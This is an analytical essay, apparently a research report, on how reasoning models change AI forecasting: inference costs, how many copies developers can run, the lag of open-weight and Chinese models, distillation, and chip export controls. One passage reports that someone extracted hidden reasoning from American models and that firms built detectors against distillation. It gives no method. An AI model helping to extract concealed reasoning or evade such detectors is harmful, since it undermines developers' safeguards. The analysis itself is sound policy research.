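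Several improvements lower the cost of running a model. A developer can distil a large model into a small one, or train a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software produces each token with less computation, and newer chips do the computation more cheaply.

Gundlach and colleagues found in the same data that the cost of reaching record scores rose while the cost of matching old scores fell, so both sides could be right about what they measured. Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long costs will keep falling for real work. Ord expected the fall to stop at some point. Epoch AI's argument holds only if a later, cheaper model with the same score can do the same job as the expensive original.

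Epoch AI recognised that its assumption might be wrong. Models below a certain size may never be good general agents, and heavily distilled ones seem to break down more easily in unfamiliar situations. Distilled models also do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmarks would overstate how fast costs fall. A better test than another benchmark would be whether companies can replace an expensive agent with a cheap one a year later without losing quality.

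Cost per task can also rise without being a sign of trouble. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now do larger tasks, which naturally take more compute. If a model uses a million tokens for an hour's work and eight million for eight hours' work, the longer task costs more in total but the same per hour of work. A better measure is the model's cost compared with what a person would be paid to do the same task.

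Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of using AI with the cost of human labour and found little reason for concern. On tasks of the length that a leading model completes half the time, the model cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and this share had not increased as models improved.

Tasks much longer than that can still be too expensive. Suppose that an attempt always costs 3% of what a person would charge, and that the chance of success halves each time the task grows by the length the model can complete half the time. For a task k times that length, the expected cost as a share of the human cost is:

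3% × 2^k

At three times the length this is 24%, and at five times it is 96%. Making the model ten times cheaper raises the break-even point from about five times the length to a little over eight. Training that doubles the length the model can handle raises it to ten times the original length. Real tasks won't follow this formula exactly, and users may not be able to tell when an attempt has failed, but the formula shows how a model that is very cheap on tasks it does well can be too expensive to use on tasks a few times longer.

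### How developers divide their compute

The number of copies a company can run also depends on how many chips it has and what else it needs them for. Developers publish little about this. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Users* estimates the compute developers use for research, training and inference, rather than the compute they own.

Available estimates differ on which use of compute is largest. Epoch AI's report on 2030 put inference at 60% to 80% of compute, while its estimate for OpenAI in 2024 attributed most compute to research and development, chiefly experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Reasoning models also make these categories harder to separate, because inference during training resembles serving users.

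Whatever the exact split, total spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

A company could run more copies of an important new model by moving chips from research or from serving customers, but its total compute limits how many it can run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published after o1, projects that a leading company in late 2027 will use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed. If each piece of work took a hundred times more inference than projected, all of the company's compute would do the work of only about 170,000 of these AIs.

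### What users pay for

Reasoning models made it harder to sell unlimited access for a flat fee. At $10 per million tokens, a $20 monthly subscription covers 4,000 short answers or only 40 long chains of thought. Companies therefore have a strong reason to limit long reasoning, send easy questions to cheaper settings, and charge heavy users more.

Software developers who pay by the token may not see the difference in cost between reasoning settings in the price list. Zhu found that a model sold at several levels of effort has the same posted price per token at each level. The higher levels cost more because they use more tokens.

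*Why the Cost of AI Keeps Magically Going Down?* (Romero, 2025) noted a March 2025 leak suggesting that OpenAI, which already had a $200 subscription, was considering products for software development and PhD-level research at $2,000, $10,000 and $20,000 a month. At the price used above, $20,000 would cover 40,000 long chains of thought. The leak is evidence that OpenAI thought some customers might pay such prices, but not that any did.

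Ord's prediction of less equal access therefore seems right when an ability is new. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a chip shortage will raise the price of the best models, and that everyday users will move to smaller ones, which will quickly match today's best. If costs fall 5 to 10 times a year, someone with a tenth of the money has to wait about 12 to 17 months for the same result. That delay is a big disadvantage for someone trying to find security flaws before an attacker does, but it matters much less to someone who wants help with a tax return.

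### How many copies a scenario should allow for

The world's supply of chips will support many agents if each one needs an ordinary amount of inference. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. The estimate uses memory because a running agent has to keep its model and the text it is working on where the chip can reach them quickly. o3's best result took 171 times as much inference as its smaller setting. If an ability required that much more inference than usual, the same memory might support only about 200,000 to a million agents using leading models, and no single company would have all of that memory.

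A scenario writer therefore has to decide how a model gains its new ability. If the ability comes from better training and is available at ordinary settings, the old premise largely holds, and the developer can run a great many copies from the first day. The return of pretraining gains in 2026 makes this case more plausible than it looked to Ord in early 2025. If the ability appears only at the most expensive setting, the number of copies could be smaller by a factor of a hundred or more.

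A year later the same company should be able to run 15 to 40 times as many copies at that level of ability, as the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 and spending on compute grows by a factor of 3 to 4. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in the world's capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing capacity. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the cost of a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying 4.6 by 3 gives an increase of about 14 times, close to the bottom of the first range.

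The lower figure is safer for counting copies, because some of the fall in prices comes from competition. A company that accepts a smaller profit charges its customers less without getting any more work from its chips.

The table applies the range to a company that could run a million copies at ordinary settings.

| | Ability works at ordinary settings | Ability takes 171 times the inference |
|---|---|---|
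| When it first appears | 1 million copies | About 6,000 |
| One year later | 15 to 40 million | About 90,000 to 230,000 |
| Two years later | 225 million to 1.6 billion | 1.3 to 9.4 million |

The two-year figures depend on neither trend slowing, which is doubtful given the decline in Roodman's rates. They also depend on the company keeping the same share of its chips for running copies. But if these trends continue, the company could run a million copies with even a very expensive ability after about a year and a half to two years.

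Two scenarios are probably the most useful for a plan that depends on having time to respond. In the first, a million copies of the system are running on the first day. In the second, there are a few thousand copies at first and a few hundred thousand within a year. The second gives officials some time to study the system while its owner can use it only for selected work, such as AI research or cyberattacks. A few thousand copies could still do serious harm in that time if they are good enough at either.

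## Whether capabilities spread faster

If developers can add reasoning to a model cheaply, or copy it from another model's answers, many developers should have a new ability within months. If each answer takes a great deal of compute, the ability should spread slowly even after someone publishes the weights, because few people have the chips to run the model. Amodei expected the first case to hold only briefly, while Ord predicted the second. Both could be right, because Amodei's prediction is about building a model and Ord's is about running one.

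### Four months from o1-preview to R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. Open-weight developers had needed much longer to match GPT-4. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, they took more than a year to match it on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with Meta's Llama 3 405B. In Scharre's projection, a developer with a tenth of the leader's money would need about 21 months to match the leader's current model.

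Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, very speculatively, that training OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as DeepSeek's R1. Several other developers also followed o1 within months. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough can spread quickly once others know it is possible, because they then put their effort into reproducing it. The four-month gap understates OpenAI's lead, however, since OpenAI had worked on o1 for some time before releasing it.

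DeepSeek's published costs made the method look inexpensive. The *Nature* version of the R1 paper reports that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1, including the R1-Zero experiment, took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek had earlier reported 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million, for V3, so reasoning added about 5% to the cost of the base model.

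The second figure became famous. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recalls the claim that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for just $6 million, and Nvidia's loss of almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Both cost figures cover only the final training, at rental prices. They leave out salaries, data, and the experiments DeepSeek ran to find methods that worked. The experiments can cost more than the final training. Epoch AI reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

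So the last step costs roughly $294,000 for an organisation that already has a model like V3 and knows the method. DeepSeek had already published V3's weights and then published the method, which put many more organisations in that position.

### Copying reasoning from examples

DeepSeek also showed that a developer could skip reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on the same 800,000 examples it had used for R1, most of them chains of thought. Epoch AI lists the results for four of these models.

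| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest of these models can run on an ordinary laptop, yet it solved more than twice as many AIME problems as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o. It did badly on the science questions, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Small models are evidently better at reasoning about school mathematics than at storing knowledge of physics and chemistry.

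Copying also took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the examples totaled around 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain V3. At this size, copying a stronger model worked better than reinforcement learning. When Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model of the same size, the model reached only 47% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps, against 72.6% for the distilled model.

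Less than two weeks after R1's release, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on far fewer examples in *s1*. They collected 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, to generate a chain of thought and an answer for each, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the results. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

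The original Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The fine-tuned model, s1, solved 15, and 17 when the software made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. o1-preview solved about 13 on average. On GPQA Diamond, s1 scored about 60%, well below o1-preview's 73%.

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, but Alibaba had already trained Qwen on trillions of tokens, including a lot of mathematics, and Google had paid to develop the teacher. Training on all 59,000 examples gave about the same results as training on the chosen 1,000, which suggests that the examples mainly taught the model to use what it already knew. The experiment shows how quickly a developer can copy reasoning once others have paid for a strong base model and a stronger teacher. It gives little evidence about how a developer without either could catch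 up.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones, and from January to May 2026 they were four months behind. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

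For cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind and estimated that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow American developers.

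| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
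| AISI | The same | First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American developers | December 2026 | 6 to 7, or 13 to 14 without following |

Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these estimates. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score, the lag would be six months instead of four. That is close to the seven-month lag for Chinese models, which makes sense because Chinese companies now build most of the strongest open-weight models.

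The measured lag also depends on the day chosen. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured it on the day each model came out, and found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day. If a follower releases a model that is four months behind and nothing better for another four months, the lag grows to eight months, and the average is six.

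The benchmarks probably favour followers. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the gap on private tests is almost twice as large, according to *How far behind are open models*. American companies also often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add two months to the American lead for this, making it about 9 months, or 15 to 16 without following. Its headline figures don't include those two months.

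In cybersecurity, the lag depends on task length. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests, and a model may get stuck because it can't plan over a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3.

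All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. That can differ from the time the followers will need to reach today's leaders, which matters after a sudden advance. Two American models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

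A scenario writer who needs a single number could reasonably assume that general ability takes six or seven months to spread. Defenders preparing for a particular hacking ability should allow for it spreading in four months.

### What followers get from the leaders

ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. IFP calculated from past relationships between compute and capability that this alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead, and it estimated that distillation reduces that lead by 6.5 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

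The 13-month estimate is plausible. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's figure implies a little over three months per doubling. Before o1, Scharre estimated that effective compute doubled every 3.8 months, which would give a lead of 15 months. But the result depends heavily on the ratio of compute. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five. At IFP's rate, that ratio would produce a lead of eight months even without distillation, which is close to the measured lag. The ratio between developers is the better guide, because countries use much of their compute for other things, but the estimate is less certain than a one-month range suggests.

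Nobody has directly measured the effect of distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do relatively well at software engineering and worse at abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. CNAS notes that this could be a sign of distillation, or that developers may have prioritized economically useful skills.

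Distillation is only one way to follow the leading developers. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. A follower can also read about a method that works and rebuild it, wait a few months and buy the leaders' training problems far more cheaply, or steal the weights. Stealing the weights gives it a working copy of the model, while distillation gives it only training data for a model it still has to train. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) singles out distillation among these channels because it may contribute a lot and could be comparatively easy to stop.

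Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. It doubts that copying ideas closes the gap, since leaders can copy ideas from followers too.

Engineers disagree about how much distillation contributes to reasoning. Beren, a blogger whose company Zyphra also distils other models, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that the copied data mostly provides a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly mundane processing of existing data, though it can bring large gains in particular areas. CNAS adds that a follower can use a leader's model to mark answers during reinforcement learning. This matters most for long software projects, which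 a simple program can't mark well.

The leaders say followers do this on a very large scale. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026). CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, and says that even a third of that exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". But CNAS puts R1's data at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third of the estimate is 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. In a September report, Anthropic raised the count to more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months. Anthropic competes with these firms and wants stricter controls on them, and outsiders can't easily check its counts.

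### Hiding the chain of thought

Experiments like s1 show why developers hide their models' reasoning. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, from which another model can learn very little, but the chain of thought shows every step. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from the start and gave users a summary. DeepSeek published R1's, which made it easy for others to train their own models on R1's reasoning.

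Hiding a model's reasoning does less to prevent copying in software work. ChinaTalk notes that when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can record every action. A follower can train a model on those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and improve the model further with reinforcement learning. Even in mathematics, researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models learned a lot from the reconstructions.

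In August 2026 someone found a way to extract hidden reasoning from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI blocked the method and added software to detect attempts at distillation. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic began charging for suspicious requests that its models refuse, and may lose 5% to 7% of its revenue because of the new measures, according to Hindustan Times. It says early evidence suggests the measures cut the data followers collect by 90% to 99%, but expects people to find ways around them.

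A cut of 90% to 99% may still leave the five firms with a lot of data. They had collected about 36 million messages a month, so they would still get between 360,000 and 3.6 million a month. At the lower rate, they would together need just over two months to collect 800,000, the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models. Some traders in China also resell access to Claude, and a few sell their customers' conversations as training data.

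The American government moved more slowly. In April 2026 a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models and promised to help companies defend themselves. That month a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Toner pointed out that the companies treated such distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* criticised the memorandum for ignoring the chips, owned or rented, that are needed to train a competing model on copied answers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objected to the term "distillation attack" because it could discredit a technique that universities and ordinary companies rely on.

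### Whether larger training runs have slowed the followers

Amodei predicted that the followers' advantage would end once reinforcement learning became expensive, and it has become expensive. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will take about 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, but the amount of compute it uses could still grow. If total compute grows fourfold a year, it will rise about 45-fold over the period, so pretraining compute will grow almost fivefold and post-training compute about 500-fold.

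Measurements of the lag show no matching slowdown. R1 came four months after o1-preview, and open-weight models were still about four months behind in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's earlier average was three months, but the difference is small for such an uncertain measure, and the lag shrank in AISI's tests. Open-weight models have also become more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks Anthropic makes its money from.

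Zhipu AI's chief executive has said that the gap with American developers may be widening. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Any widening is too recent to show clearly in the averages.

So larger training runs have probably made it harder to follow the leaders, but they haven't slowed the followers much so far. Distillation would explain part of this, because it spares followers some of the expensive trial and error. In that case, the lag should grow in 2027 if the new defences against distillation hold and followers also find it harder to get chips. Anthropic has written two scenarios for 2028 about this possibility. In one, the United States tightens controls on chips and distillation and keeps a commanding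 lead. In the other, it doesn't tighten them and China stays close. The speed of diffusion in these scenarios depends on what governments and companies decide, whereas before o1 scenario writers could derive it from the falling cost of training.

### From training chips to rented ones

American export controls originally focused on the chips best suited to training, as ARI's *DeepSeek distillation and AI IP theft* notes. The October 2023 rules limited a chip's total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main limit was 4,800, and Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The rules also limited a chip's performance relative to its size.

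Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below these limits. It scores about 2,400, so a developer needs nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. But generating text depends more on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory, which the rules did not restrict. The H20 reads about 4 trillion bytes a second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. This advantage shrinks when an operator serves many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

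The H20 chip was legal to export because it was poor at training, but it was good at running reasoning models. It could also help train them, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write a huge number of answers. The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, but in July it agreed to let sales resume.

Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. From October 2023, American suppliers could not ship advanced chips to other countries for companies based in China, but the rule did not expressly cover renting out computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had even advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. Data centres in Malaysia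 and neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand.

The new rule aims to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports, and has several parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. At 15,800 each, that is about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, and that chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes.
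- Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that the rule also applies when someone else uses rented chips to train or supply models for Chinese customers.
- Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, because BIS thinks chips sent there may end up in China.
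- The rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS had already said it would not enforce.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what its developers can use to train their most advanced models. The latter is equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. By the end of 2028, China would reach a given level of frontier compute a little over a month later for every tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months. Chinese models' capabilities would probably be delayed less, because distillation makes up for some of the missing compute.

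It is uncertain how much the rule will stop. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, and a company such as TikTok's owner ByteDance could say its chips are for this. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and some Chinese companies already get chips through intermediaries. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly.

### Having a model and being able to run it

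The rental rule applies to running models as well as training them, so it may affect who can use an open-weight model on a large scale. Suppose a Chinese company rents 760 H100s, just under the limit, to run the model from the first section's worked example. If the chips run at a tenth of their maximum speed, they generate about 33 billion tokens a day, enough for 650,000 long chains of thought. That is plenty for a university, a medium-sized firm or a criminal group. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users. If each asked one question a day that needed a long chain of thought, ByteDance would need about 440,000 H100s.

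A lack of chips hardly slows the spread of capabilities when the number of tasks is small. One of AISI's simulated network attacks used 100 million tokens, which at advertised prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. It had also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

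This supports the exception Ord later added about misuse, and limits his broader claim that weights lose value when inference is expensive. Carrying out a few hundred attacks takes little more than the weights, so defenders have only the months before an open-weight model catches up to prepare. Using the same model across an economy also takes data centres, and a country short of chips may wait much longer for those.

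## Whether scenario writers could have foreseen the shift

People who call the shift to reasoning models unanticipated could mean that nobody knew extra inference compute would improve a model, that nobody knew when the shift would come, or that nobody had worked out its effects on costs, laws and competition. Researchers had published the mechanism years before o1. Forecasters did much worse at predicting the timing, and the consequences still get little attention in some scenarios from 2025 and 2026.

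### The mechanism was in print by 2022

In April 2021 Andy Jones published *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He used the same method as AlphaGo Zero to train many AI players of Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He then compared how much compute they needed for training and for searching before each move to reach a given strength. Ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the search. Villalobos and Atkinson later used his results for their own exchange rates between training and inference compute. Jones had measured inference scaling quite precisely, but only for a game with exact rules and a clear winner.

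In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed something similar for language models, in the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model wrote out its reasoning in the same style. On a set of school word problems, Google's largest model went from 18% correct to 57%. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a chain of thought lets a model spend more computation on problems with more steps. They also tested whether the computation alone helped, by having the model print a row of dots in place of the reasoning. The model did no better than when it answered immediately, so the content of the chain mattered.

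Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described a method called STaR. A model writes out its reasoning on many problems, the researchers keep the reasoning that reaches the right answer, and the model trains on it before trying again. DeepSeek trained R1 with a related but more elaborate method.

These papers make o1 look more predictable than it was, because the idea behind it was known in 2023 but had not yet worked very well. Epoch AI recalled in early 2025 that researchers had long suspected reinforcement learning could be the key to much better reasoning in language models. But attempts to improve reasoning with techniques such as the tree search used in board games had brought only modest gains until 2024, and the original GPT-4 gained little when simply told to think for longer.

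### Two writers who used it in their projections

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, included the tradeoff between training and inference compute in an economic model of AI progress. He wanted to estimate the time between AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In his model, each task requires a certain amount of training compute. A developer that has trained its AI with less can still automate the task by using more compute to run it, up to a limit.

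Suppose a task requires a training run of 10^29 FLOP, and each tenfold shortfall multiplies the running cost by 30 (an invented rate). A developer with a run of 10^28 FLOP could automate the task at once, at 30 times the cost, and the cost would fall as its training runs grew. This resembles the expensive, gradual arrival that Ord described in 2025. Davidson had therefore described both the mechanism and one of its main consequences, but the trade-off between training and running compute was a single setting in a large model whose main results concerned the speed of the whole transition. He didn't predict a new training method that would suddenly make this trade-off much more useful.

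Aschenbrenner came closest to foreseeing the shift, three months before o1-preview. In *Situational Awareness* he wrote that models could use only a few hundred tokens well on a problem, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. If they learned to plan and to notice their own mistakes, they might use millions, the equivalent of months of work. Citing Jones's results for Hex, he guessed that 10,000 times the inference compute might be equivalent to about 1,000 times the pretraining compute. Ord's rule of thumb, published eight months later, gives about 600 times. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI that spring and may have known things that most scenario writers could not have known.

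Even so, he overlooked the effect that long answers could have on his forecast of 100 million automated researchers. He assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, and he used that rate both to convert a model's tokens into thinking time and to calculate how many copies a company could run. At a fixed rate, a model that thinks for a month costs no more per hour than one that thinks for a minute. The cost per hour of work rises only if the model needs more tokens than a person would for the same job, and the preview of o3 needed far more. At its larger setting, it used 57 million tokens on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which at 100 tokens a minute comes to 9,500 hours, or more than four working years.

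### Dated forecasts and what happened

Forecasts of mathematical ability are the easiest to check, because competitions and benchmarks give clear results.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the MATH benchmark | 2021 | 12.7% in June 2022, and about 50% in 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | Less than 8% likely | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
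| Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, on the same | 2022 | More than 16% likely | The same |
| Superforecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, on the same | 2022 | 2.3% likely | The same |
| AI experts in that tournament, on the same | 2022 | 8.6% likely | The same |

More than two years before o1, Google's Minerva set a record on the MATH benchmark that beat the prediction of Steinhardt's forecasters by 37.6 points. Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer per problem and 50.3% by taking the most common of many answers, so 16.7 points of that margin came from using more inference compute. The forecast would still have been far too low without the extra answers, but anyone who examined the error could have learned that compute per question was also worth forecasting.

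Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved the Olympiad scores, each solving five of the six problems. One unlikely event can't show that a forecast of 8% was unreasonable. But the tournament's forecasters also underestimated progress on several other benchmarks, so they seem to have expected slower progress in general.

They also made their forecasts three years before the result. Much clearer evidence came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points on that year's Olympiad, one short of gold. AlphaProof had learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs that a program could check, and it took up to three days on some problems. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry. By then, a scenario writer who followed the news had good reason to include a branch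 in which reinforcement learning and long computation worked.

Scenario writers who extended existing trends would have underestimated the speed of progress. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor to the British scenarios of 2023, cites METR's finding that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. It also reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At the seven-month rate, it would have reached only about 40 minutes, too low by a factor of almost 20. Reaching 12 hours took seven and a half doublings, or about one every three months. Both the 4-minute and 12-hour estimates are uncertain, and METR's tasks are mostly software work of the kind that suits reinforcement learning.

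*What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, got the direction of the shift right. In its version of 2024, companies stop training much larger models and spend their money on fine-tuning and distilling the ones they have, and the largest training run stays at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest models actually released in 2024 used close to that much training compute. Kokotajlo's team now says he predicted the rise of both chain of thought and inference scaling. One success among many scenarios could be luck, but it makes it hard to argue that no scenario writer could have imagined the shift.

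### Epoch AI's forecast of what would come next

In the same early-2025 article, Epoch AI tried to predict what reasoning models would be good at. It expected AI systems to become better than any human at what it called pure reasoning tasks, where pretraining data contains much of the relevant knowledge and a program can easily check the answer. It gave roughly a 3 in 5 chance that an AI would surpass top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. To count, a system would have to correctly prove or disprove an arbitrary mathematical statement within 30 days, more often than any individual mathematician could.

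Epoch AI thought agents that use a computer reliably would come significantly later. It gave the example of video editing, where instructions for the software are easy to find online but the judgement behind a good edit is not written down anywhere. Checking whether an edit is good also requires an expensive human opinion. Epoch AI therefore expected a strange period in which AI could outdo the best mathematicians and still struggle with ordinary office software.

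The deadline for the theorem question is more than a year away. The Olympiad results in 2025 and the open problems that OpenAI's model began solving in 2026 suggest the answer will be yes, but a system can solve many chosen problems and still fail on arbitrary ones.

Computer use has progressed faster than Epoch AI's account suggested. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, OpenAI's Operator scored 38% in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 73% in February 2026, roughly the same as the people the benchmark's creators had tested. AI 2027 had erred in the other direction by predicting 65% for the middle of 2025, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 61% at the end of that September. (The benchmark's creators revised some tasks in between, which makes these comparisons approximate.)

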